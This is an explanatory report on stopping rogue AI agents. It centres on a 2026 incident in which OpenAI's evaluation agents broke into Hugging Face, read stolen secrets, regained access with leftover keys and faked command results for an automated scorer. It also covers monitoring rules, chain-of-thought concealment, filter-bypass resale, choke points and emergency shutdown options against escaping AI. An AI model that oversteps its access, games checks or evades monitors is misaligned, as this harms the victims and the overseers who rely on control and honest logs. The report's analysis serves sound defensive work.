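OpenAI reports that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although other staff had seen it in May and June. Takedown companies in 2007 lost days because they would not share their lists of phishing sites with one another. In OpenAI's case, the evidence was already inside the company but didn't reach the people deciding whether to restart.

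### From break-in to shutdown

Besides OpenAI's report, sources on the two weeks that followed include Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and its later forensic account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the software developer Willison (2026), reconstructs the events from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. Times are in UTC.

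| Date in July | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 02:28 | First of about 17,600 agent actions that investigators recovered | Hugging Face |
| 11, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server first reveals internal data to the agents | OpenAI |
| 11, 16:07 | Agents first run their own commands on a Hugging Face server | OpenAI |
| 13, 14:14 | Last recovered action, on the day Hugging Face cuts off access | Hugging Face, Wijk and colleagues |
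| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it | Hugging Face |
| 19, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own network | OpenAI |
| 19, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the evaluation and revokes credentials from this day | OpenAI, Willison |
| 20 | The companies learn that they are investigating the same incident | OpenAI, Willison |
| 23 | OpenAI's staff report that everything using the research model's family has been shut down | OpenAI |
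| 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version | OpenAI |

The accounts mostly agree. The recovered actions begin two days before the break-in because they come from logs on an outside sandbox that the agents used to prepare for the break-in. Hugging Face says the agents were inside its systems for roughly two and a half days, which fits OpenAI's start time. Wijk and colleagues' analysis of the agents' logs supports 13 July as the day the agents lost access.

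The sources differ on when the companies were first in contact. OpenAI gives 17 July and Willison 16 July, while The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, citing Reuters, gives around 20 July. The difference matters little, because OpenAI first wrote as an ordinary customer asking whether the attack had affected its data, and neither company yet knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

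The shutdown dates are less certain than the break-in dates. OpenAI let the outside researchers examine events only up to 13 July, so the later dates come mainly from OpenAI's own account.

| Delay | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction by the victim | First data revealed, 11 July | Last recovered action, 13 July | 58 hours |
| Detection at the source | Agents regain internet access, 8 July | OpenAI's alert, 19 July | 11.5 days |
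| Attribution | First data revealed, 11 July | Companies compare evidence, 20 July | 9 days |
| Further running after eviction | Last recovered action, 13 July | OpenAI begins stopping the evaluation, 19 July | 6.1 days |
| Response to the July alert | Alert, 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI begins stopping the evaluation, 17:37 | 5.6 hours |
| Full shutdown | Alert, 19 July | Last known version shut down, 29 July | 10 days |

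Counting from the alert on 27 June, OpenAI took 22 days to begin stopping the evaluation for good. No human operator was trying to keep the agents running, and OpenAI controlled the machines their model ran on.

Hugging Face's 58 hours are close to the mean lifetime of a phishing site in 2007, but the phishing figure leaves out the time before anyone reported the site, so Hugging Face was relatively fast. It has not published the exact time it first noticed the intrusion, which spread over a weekend. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

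Hugging Face may also have been lucky. A large share of the agents' runs ended at about the same time early on 12 July, including those of every agent that Wijk and colleagues had identified as a central coordinator. The researchers don't know why. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply, much as some phishing sites go offline without anyone removing them. The remaining agents still copied private source code in the early hours of 13 July.

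Ending individual runs did not necessarily end the work, because it was saved on the message board. About ten hours after the board began, its founder gave a summary of its research to a newly arrived agent, which went on to coordinate hundreds of others. After that point, shutting down only the founder would have stopped very little of the work.

### Why eviction did not stop the agents

Hugging Face could close the flaws, rebuild its machines and replace its credentials. But the model was running at OpenAI, and the agents had reached Hugging Face through several other organisations' services.

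The agents' main base was a sandbox that a customer rented from Modal, a cloud computing company. The customer had left it open, which let anyone on the internet run code there. Modal's chief technology officer told Reuters that the agents had not compromised Modal's own platform (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). The agents also stored stolen data and attack files in someone's account at a company OpenAI does not name, using a password they found in an archive of leaked text. They controlled the Hugging Face servers through a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site, which the servers checked for new commands every five seconds.

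OpenAI (2026) reports that the agents entered four accounts, each on a different service, during the incident and only read two of those accounts. The agents also used free web tools, including sites that take screenshots or store text, without breaking into them.

Each of these companies could have removed only a small part of the operation, and most had little reason to suspect anything. A screenshot service, for example, just receives a request for a screenshot. Modal or its customer could have closed the sandbox that the agents used as their main base, but the agents would have kept running and could have looked for another. The rock-phish gang similarly put replaceable relays in front of hidden main servers. In this case, however, a legitimate company operated the main servers and would have had good reason to act if it had known.

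The borrowed services also made that company hard to identify. On 16 July, Hugging Face did not know whether the attacker was using a commercial model or an open-weight one. Its investigation found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, but neither company has said when Hugging Face first noticed the name or whether it was recognisable.

OpenAI made the connection partly by accident. While investigating the alert of 19 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and this comparison made each company's evidence much more informative.

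The six-day gap between eviction and shutdown led to further damage, this time to OpenAI. On 13 July, agents had stolen a key that let them create administrator credentials for Artifactory. On 19 July, agents in a separate evaluation, running on a different model, found the key in storage that anyone on the system could read and used it to regain control. These agents could reuse what earlier ones had left behind, whereas a phishing gang has to rebuild what it loses. Cleaning up after such an incident therefore requires removing the stolen keys and tools as well as stopping the agents.

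### Shutting down at the source

OpenAI's response on 19 July was quick compared with phishing takedowns, but the agents worked faster. In the five and a half hours between the alert and when the first runs were stopped, they read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own security monitoring. The agents then took control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account, which responders deleted early the next morning.

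After the evaluation was stopped, the wider shutdown took several more steps. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work using the research model's family was shut down and the weights were locked. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. On 28 July, OpenAI announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model. The next day it shut down another, little-used version from the same family.

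Some of this delay may have occurred because the urgent danger had passed once the evaluation stopped. Even so, OpenAI needed ten days to find every running version, although it held all the weights and faced no resistance. The time needed to remove an AI model therefore depends on whether removal means stopping one run, one evaluation or every version of the model. OpenAI also kept the weights in restricted storage, so it could restart the model.

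### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's main change since the incident is a deadline for pausing suspicious activity. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that examine the model's internal activity, written reasoning and actions. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something concerning. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

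The main change is to the burden of proof. On 27 June, responders confirmed that the scanning was real, but staff let the evaluation continue. Under the new rule, a real violation is a reason to pause if OpenAI classes it as serious enough.

The rule would probably have helped on 19 July as well. A pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come at 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. But the alert was about unusual use of credentials. Responders only later linked it to the evaluation, and they could not have paused the right runs until they knew which ones were responsible. OpenAI is building tools that can stop every run of a given type at once, which would let staff act before they knew exactly which runs were responsible.

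OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the company's current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI tested the monitoring on an incident it had already studied in detail, so the result is weak evidence of how well the monitoring would catch an unfamiliar one.

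This monitoring also depends on records that a model might learn to manipulate. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes research showing that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real aims. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the company designs its training to make such concealment less likely. Records of actions can be wrong too. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 logs in which agents had faked the result of a command. The fakes were small tests and easy to spot, and the agents seem to have meant them for the automated scorer rather than for people. OpenAI maintains that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors see. Still, a responder with 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm needs logs that agents can't alter.

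The monitoring is compulsory for training and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the more advanced model OpenAI was preparing in August, it covers all tool use. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. People still make the final decision, but the company is working on stopping evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page, and eventually on fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

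OpenAI took the compromised service offline on the day it found the problem. Its mistake in early July was to restart the evaluations two days later without understanding what the agents had been doing, and a fast pause would not have prevented that. Its new procedures also specify who can approve a restart, which could matter more than the 30 minutes in a case like this.

Victims can prepare too. When Hugging Face tried to analyse its logs with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days. It advises other companies to have such a model ready in advance.

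### Closing accounts

Banning accounts is the simplest kind of removal, but it can still take days. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, describes one case. In mid-September, Anthropic detected what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organisations. A few of the attacks succeeded. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the group's accounts as it identified them and notified the affected organisations.

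The company took ten days to respond, even though it can close an account almost instantly. It spent most of that time working out how far the operation extended and which accounts belonged to it, as OpenAI did in July. The ten days are counted from detection, so they exclude the time the group was active before that.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive accounts since February 2024. Like ICANN's enforcement figures, such totals count actions but don't show how long the abuse lasted or whether it stopped. Some banned users come back. A Russian influence operation that OpenAI calls Stop News appeared in its October 2024 report and again in its October 2025 report.

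### Suing the resellers

A ban works less well if the abuser is using somebody else's account. Microsoft faced this problem with a group it calls Storm-2139, which collected customers' stolen keys to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. The group resold the access along with software for bypassing the safety filters, and some buyers used it to make sexual images of celebrities.

Microsoft could revoke each stolen key, but the resellers would still have their software and could find more keys. According to its court complaint, Microsoft discovered the misuse in July 2024. It sued in federal court in Virginia that December, and the court allowed it to seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

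The lawsuit took nearly five months to prepare, far longer than revoking a key, but it reached the people behind the operation. After the seizure, members of the group tried to delete web pages, code and parts of the system that relayed customers' requests. Some emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. Microsoft has not published figures on how much the reselling fell or for how long, and other groups continued to steal model access. The operation was also unusually visible, because every request it sold had to pass through Microsoft's service. If the group had resold access to hijacked model servers instead, no single company could have seen all the requests.

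### Withdrawing a model from everyone

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models from all customers, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Anthropic restored them 19 days later, on 1 July.

The restriction lasted 19 days, but that figure doesn't measure how quickly a model can be withdrawn. The order did avoid the step that took most of the time in the other cases, which was finding particular users or agents. Any agent in the world that depended on one of those models would have lost access along with everyone else and would have needed another model to continue.

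The order hurt every lawful customer, which makes such an order a poor remedy for a single misused account. It also worked only because Anthropic held the weights and complied. The same order could not have recalled an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

### Has any agent been beyond everyone's reach?

In all these cases, a known company controlled the model and was willing to stop it, or did so under a legal order. The same is true of other recent incidents, such as those at Anthropic and Meta, which have both disclosed that their models broke into real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). There appears to be no confirmed public case of an agent causing harm that no company or authority could stop.

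The closest examples involve hijacked model servers. The attack tool that Sysdig observed used a model on a stranger's machine, so no model company could have cut off its access. But it attacked only a practice network, and nobody has shown that whoever started it was unable to stop it. The agent that Symantec found had no confirmed infections.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none exists. Hugging Face had a log of thousands of the attacker's actions and still could not tell which model was behind them. It found out because the agents also attacked their own developer, which noticed and contacted Hugging Face. An agent running on its operator's own hardware would have no developer watching it, and a victim that evicted it might never find out whether it was still running.

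If the agents had used an open-weight model on rented machines, Hugging Face could have shut them out just as quickly, but it would then have had to trace them through the Modal customer's sandbox to a hosting provider and persuade that provider to act, perhaps while an operator moved them elsewhere. In August, OpenAI predicted that open-source models would soon match the capabilities its agents had shown.

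## Which choke points stop many deployments at once

A choke point is a company or resource that many deployments depend on, so one action there stops many of them. OpenAI was a choke point in the July 2026 incident, which it could end because all of the agents ran on models it controlled.

Researchers have suggested choke points for most kinds of cybercrime, usually after noticing that a few companies served a large share of the criminals. In *Concentrating Correctly on Cybercrime Concentration* (2015), Clayton, Moore and Christin reviewed a decade of these studies and warned that such concentration may not offer any way to stop the crime.

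Some apparent concentrations are artifacts of the data. In the 2007 phishing figures, for example, Clayton and colleagues trace much of the difference between banks to the fact that only some takedown companies were reading PhishTank. Other concentrations are real, but the criminals could easily do without them. Competent hosts remove abuse quickly, so it builds up at slow hosts that nobody chose. And if criminals use a registrar only because it is cheap, turning them away raises their costs a little and scatters them among its competitors, where they are harder to track.

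Four questions help to decide whether a choke point is worth using:

- How many deployments depend on it?
- How quickly can the company that controls it act?
- How long would a replacement take to find, and what would it cost?
- How much lawful use would stop as well?

The second and third questions need to be answered together. If a company closes an abusive account *t* days after it opens, and the abuser needs *s* days to get another, the abuser can work for *t*/(*t* + *s*) of the time. If closing the account takes 30 days and replacing it takes five, the abuser can work 86% of the time. Closing it in one day reduces that to 17%. An abuser who keeps a spare account ready loses no time, so defenders have to find the spares too.

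### Banks, registrars and spam

The best-known search for a choke point is *Click Trajectories* (2011), in which Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues studied spam that advertised medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. They collected nearly a billion links over three months in 2010, recorded which registrars and hosts the shops used, and placed more than 100 orders to see which banks took the money.

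| Service | Largest supplier's share | Alternatives | Cost of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrar | Almost 40% | About 900 accredited registrars | Under $1 for a domain bought in bulk |
| Web hosting | Over 10% | Thousands of providers and millions of hacked machines | $5 to $200 per thousand hacked machines |
| Bank | Over 60% | Few banks willing to take such customers | At least five days, plus money the bank holds back |

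Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods advertised in the spam. This percentage is weighted by spam volume, so it does not show each bank's share of sales. The banks also proved hard to replace. When the researchers placed more orders over the next four months, many sellers had changed banks, but only one bank was new to the study.

Brand owners soon put the idea into practice. A company would buy a counterfeit of its own product, find out which bank account received the money, and complain to the card network, whose rules forbid banks to serve such sellers. To measure the results, several of the same researchers kept buying, completing 429 purchases over two years from 40 "affiliate programmes", businesses that run the shops and pay spammers a commission. Accounts usually disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The table shows what happened after a seller stopped using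 an account.

| Next purchase from the same seller | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Never succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Most sellers who received complaints moved to another bank, and they were hardly more likely to stop selling than sellers without complaints. The results differed greatly between products, however. For software, 38% of the accounts with complaints were followed by no further successful purchases, compared with 18% of those without. For medicines, the figures were 13% and 18%, so we see no sign that complaints put pharmacies out of business. Only 16 software accounts and 32 pharmacy accounts drew complaints, so these percentages are imprecise.

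Persistence probably explains the difference. One major software company complained about every programme it could find, then pursued each new account, while the complaints about pharmacies were patchier. Savage (2013), who worked on both studies, reported that 90% of the counterfeit-software programmes folded and that new ones shut down quickly. This is compatible with the 38% because a programme could lose several accounts before it closed. In January 2012 a leading seller wrote that "the sun is setting" on the trade.

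Time offline can't explain this result, because a seller whose accounts last up to 30 days and take five to replace would be open for most of the year. The sellers also lost the money their banks had held back, which could exceed $1 million, and banks had little reason to accept a customer who was certain to bring complaints. Levchenko and colleagues had proposed a faster method, in which the banks that issue cards to American customers would refuse payments to a list of banks known to serve spammers. They thought investigators could update the list more quickly than sellers could open new accounts.

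Sellers found ways to resist. McCoy (2016) describes payment processors that screened out investigators' test purchases and shared blacklists of suspected investigators. Some pharmacies demanded photo identification, which drove away real customers too, and one spammer complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. Two programmes that sold software stopped selling the complaining company's products and were able to keep their banks because no other company complained.

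Registrars are much easier to replace. In December 2009 the registry for China's .cn domains began to require paper identity documents, and the lowest price, which had once been as low as 15 cents, rose to about $10. *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, 2011) found that spammers stopped registering .cn domains almost immediately. For about six weeks they kept using .cn domains they had stockpiled, then they switched to Russia's .ru domains. The total amount of spam did not change.

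The following September, the large American registrar eNom agreed to act on reports of illegal pharmacies. Liu and colleagues knew of 1,223 pharmacy domains registered with eNom, which suspended 67% of them. But eNom had registered only 9% of the pharmacy domains in the study, so the suspensions affected about 6% of the total. Most of the suspensions came more than seven weeks after the researchers had finished collecting the spam that advertised those domains. By then one programme had moved 100 domains to another registrar.

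### Payments for AI

Disrupting payments works best against a business with many customers who won't switch to a less convenient payment method. vDOS, for example, sold attacks that flood a website with traffic until it goes offline. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) used vDOS's leaked customer database to study what happened after researchers and police disrupted its PayPal payments. Customers who had paid through regulated services were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin. The data end in 2016, and cryptocurrency is easier to use now, so the effect today may be smaller.

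Groups that resell stolen access to AI models and sites that charge for fake sexual images of real people depend on customers in the same way. Someone could buy access from such a group, trace the payment and complain, as the software company did. The complainant would need standing under the card network's rules, and a model company whose access was being sold would have a strong case.

The operator of a single agent buys services rather than selling them, and needs only one supplier who accepts a stolen card or cryptocurrency. A very active agent is estimated to cost $75 a day, so the payments would also be too small to stand out. If the agent runs on hijacked hardware, there is no payment to block. Payment services could therefore pressure a criminal business and still be unable to stop an agent that is already running.

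### Model companies and stolen keys

The company that hosts a closed model is a nearly ideal choke point. Every agent that uses the model depends on the company, which can act within minutes once it knows what to stop. It can close only the abusive accounts without other customers noticing. It can also withdraw the model entirely, but that cuts off every customer, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June.

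But an operator may easily find another model, because many agent programs can switch to another company's endpoint with a change of settings. If a company takes a day to notice an abusive account and the operator opens another in an hour, the operator can work 96% of the time. A check that delayed each new account by five days would reduce this to 17%, even if the company detected abuse no faster.

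AI companies could make bans more effective by telling one another whom they have banned. Takedown firms suffered badly from not sharing their lists of phishing sites. Forwarding a suspected phishing address harms nobody if it turns out to be wrong, but a customer banned by mistake could lose access to every leading model at once, so a shared ban list would need a quick way to appeal. The list would also do nothing about open-weight models.

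A stolen key is a choke point if many agents share it, because revoking it cuts them all off from the account. This interrupts no legitimate user except the owner, who needs a new key anyway. Revoking one key is less effective when thieves have many others, which is why Microsoft also went after the resellers. GitHub helps reduce the supply of stolen keys by scanning public code for exposed ones and alerting the companies that issued them, so they can revoke a key before a thief uses it. Keys that expire after an hour limit the damage even if nobody notices the theft, unless the thief has also broken into the system that renews them.

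### Cloud providers and chips

A cloud provider can switch off a rented machine in minutes, whether the model on it is open or closed, but this doesn't affect deployments that run elsewhere. SentinelLABS found that the largest cloud companies hosted 32% of exposed Ollama servers, and home and telecom networks hosted another 32%. If the largest cloud companies shut down all of theirs, about two-thirds would remain. These servers mostly run small models, however. Deployments of the largest models probably depend much more on rented hardware, because few people own enough GPUs to run them.

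Identity checks would let providers stop some abusers before they start. But even if an agent can't pass them, a person can pass them on its behalf or sell it an existing account. Some providers check so little that researchers were able to rent servers under a false name. The .cn episode suggests that strict checks at some providers will send abusers to others. The checks would still limit abuse if those other providers had few GPUs to rent, since high-end processors are much scarcer than domain names.

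In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to make sure their foreign resellers did the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2025 President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal, and the department does not appear to have issued a final rule.

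Even if finalized, such a rule would have missed an American using a stolen identity, or a foreign customer of a foreign provider. It would have been most useful after an incident, when investigators need to know who rented a machine. Lawful customers would have had some extra paperwork and lost some privacy, but this would have burdened them far less than having providers shut down machines on suspicion.

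Another proposal would put the choke point in the chip. Axios describes a 2024 plan from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for AI chips that work only with a valid licence. The licence issuer could stop a chip anywhere by letting its licence expire, including chips in private hands that no cloud provider can reach. Versions of the technology already exist, but they would need to withstand determined attempts to bypass them, and the countries with access to the chips would have to agree to use them.

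Licensing chips would not affect the millions of processors already sold, and smaller models run on ordinary computers. It could also do serious harm to lawful users. If the licensing system failed, or an attacker took it over, hospitals and businesses could lose their computing along with the rogue deployment. Licences that lasted for weeks would make a brief failure harmless, but a misused chip could then keep running for weeks.

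### Removing models from download sites

Sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai, which specialises in image models, distribute open weights to very large numbers of people. The sites can delete a model within minutes, but anyone who has already downloaded it can upload it again.

In April 2024 Microsoft withdrew its WizardLM-2 model about a day after releasing it, because the company had skipped a required safety test. Users had already copied and re-uploaded the model. That August the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image model, from its Hugging Face page. A copy labelled as a mirror soon appeared on the same site under another account.

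Civitai's removals were larger. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, it banned models designed to imitate real people, which users often used to make sexual images without consent. In July, the news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 such models to Hugging Face. The payment companies evidently got one site to change its policy but could not keep the models offline.

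Media piracy followed the same pattern. Clayton and colleagues cite a study of more than 300 sites that people used to share pirated films and music. When a site became stricter, uploaders tended to move to less cooperative ones, although some piracy continued on the strict sites.

A rough calculation suggests that a site would have to remove a dangerous model before many people download it. Suppose one downloader in a thousand would upload a removed model again, though this rate is only an assumption and would be higher for a popular model. After 100 downloads, there is about a 10% chance that at least one person will restore it. After 1,000 downloads the chance is 63%, and after 10,000 it is almost certain. A site may be able to contain a dangerous model it finds on the first day, but removing a famous one after a year can only make it less convenient to get.

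That inconvenience can still help, because many programs download a model automatically by its name and will fail if the name no longer works. An agent that fetched its weights from a public site whenever it copied itself would have to find another source. New users might also give up or choose a safer model. None of this affects a copy that is already running. Researchers who study the model also lose their usual source.

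### Scattered servers, few model families

The exposed Ollama servers are spread over 4,032 networks, but they run similar models. Meta's Llama was the top model family, followed by Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2, whether SentinelLABS counted servers, sightings or days online. The servers also had a file format in common, with 48% using the same compressed one. The researchers call this a "governance inversion", in which thousands of people are responsible for the servers but all of them rely on a few companies' decisions about what to release.

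These developers look like an excellent choke point on the first question of the test, but their control ends with the release. SentinelLABS concludes that no central action could turn the servers off. The software company Gold Coders had a similar position in online investment fraud. According to Clayton and colleagues, three-quarters of one type of fraudulent investment site ran its code, which made it very easy for new fraudsters to start. Stopping Gold Coders might have discouraged newcomers, but the existing sites already had the code.

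Operators could also easily replace a disabled model. At least 40,694 of the servers, 23% of the total, held both a Llama and a Qwen2 model. If Meta had somehow disabled every copy of Llama, the operators of those servers could have switched to Qwen2 without downloading anything. A developer that restricts its models when others don't may lose users to its competitors.

The concentration among suppliers is more useful for decisions about future models. Before releasing a model, a developer can test it for dangerous abilities, leave certain material out of its training data, or first offer it through an endpoint that the developer can close. When three companies supply most of the models people run, persuading them to take these precautions would affect a large share of later deployments. This would work only if the next capable open model came from a company that had agreed to them. As with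 the banks, the agreement would have to cover nearly all suppliers.

A flaw in how models in the shared file format process text could expose a large share of the servers at once. In nearly every case, fixing the flaw would be better than leaving it open for police to disable rogue agents, because criminals could use it too and most of the servers belong to people who have done nothing wrong.

### When ordinary measures fail

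An agent that had copied its own weights to thousands of networks would be beyond all of these choke points. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, considers what the United States could attempt alone and at short notice. It covers only an AI that is spreading worldwide and about to cause a catastrophe.

The most violent option is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude. Each explosion's electromagnetic pulse would induce high voltages in wires and could destroy electronics on the ground. At full strength, the pulse would produce about 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. But a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside, and large data centres may be among the better-shielded buildings.

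An attack would also require many weapons, because each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. The pulses might also damage the power grid more than the data centres, leaving people without electricity while the AI recovered from backups.

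Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but still extremely harmful. Governments could interfere with the routing system that directs traffic between networks, disrupt the domain name system, or physically disconnect important equipment. Vermeer expects major practical obstacles and severe harm to essential services, and doubts that a shutdown would be complete, because the internet has so many alternative routes. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed that paper before publication, points out that a partial shutdown could still disrupt the AI, though it would probably keep spreading.

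A partial internet shutdown could shrink the population of rogue copies, even if some connections survived, by making copying slower than removal. But defenders need the internet too, so the shutdown could also slow removal. If it halved the copying rate and doubled the time each copy lasted, each copy would leave as many successors as before.

The third option is to send software after the AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would multiply and compete with the AI for computing resources, and a "hunter/killer" AI that would find and delete it. Both are speculative, and defenders could lose control of either. The Welchia worm of 2003 is a discouraging precedent. It removed another worm, Blaster, from infected computers and tried to install the patch against it, but generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks itself.

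Gruetzemacher thinks hunting software would be more useful for cleaning up after other measures had contained the AI. The software would probably need as much freedom to act as the AI it was pursuing. Cleaning up could be very difficult, because an AI might hide its weights across many household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts it when restrictions end. A government would therefore have to plan for a shutdown that lasted until it was confident nothing remained, which could be much longer than the emergency.

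### The case for preparing anyway

Gruetzemacher's framework, published in May 2026, sorts emergency measures by how much they would disrupt.

| Class | Examples | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Isolating a system, or stopping the work of a single data centre | Limited to that facility's users |
| 1 | Shutting down groups of data centres or parts of the network | Serious disruption to businesses and public services |
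| 2 | Shutting off power or industrial production | Catastrophic, with billions of people probably affected |

The framework also separates accidents from deliberate resistance by an AI. For accidents, such as many agents reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers that act automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too quickly. A breaker that fails should disconnect the system. For an AI that actively resists control, the framework calls for deliberate steps of increasing severity, which officials keep in place until they have confirmed that the threat is gone. Automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for class 2 because a false alarm would be a disaster.

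Most of the case for preparing concerns the easier measures. Companies could install circuit breakers in data centres now with little political difficulty, and the breakers would also help with ordinary failures. Preparation could also make drastic measures less harmful. If a country has stored food and medicine and its hospitals have backup power, its leaders can order a shutdown sooner, with less fear that it will kill more people than the AI would. Vermeer also wants governments to coordinate before a crisis, since other countries are much less likely to misread an action they have already discussed.

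Rehearsals would reveal some of the problems in advance. For *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran four sessions of an exercise in which participants acted as senior US security officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants had to work out what the attack meant and recommend a response to the president. Such exercises could also include the cloud and network companies that would have to carry out the orders.

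Gruetzemacher adds that good preparation might deter an AI from trying to take control, because it would be less sure of succeeding. This is the weakest part of the case, since it assumes that the AI weighs its chances this way and believes people would use the measures.

The strongest objection to a shutdown system is that somebody could misuse it. Governments already cut off the internet to suppress protests, and a tested way of disconnecting a whole country would make that easier. An attacker who gained control of the system could cause the damage it was meant to prevent. These dangers grow with the size of the system, so it makes sense to build switches for individual data centres first, and to require several independent people to approve any wider shutdown.
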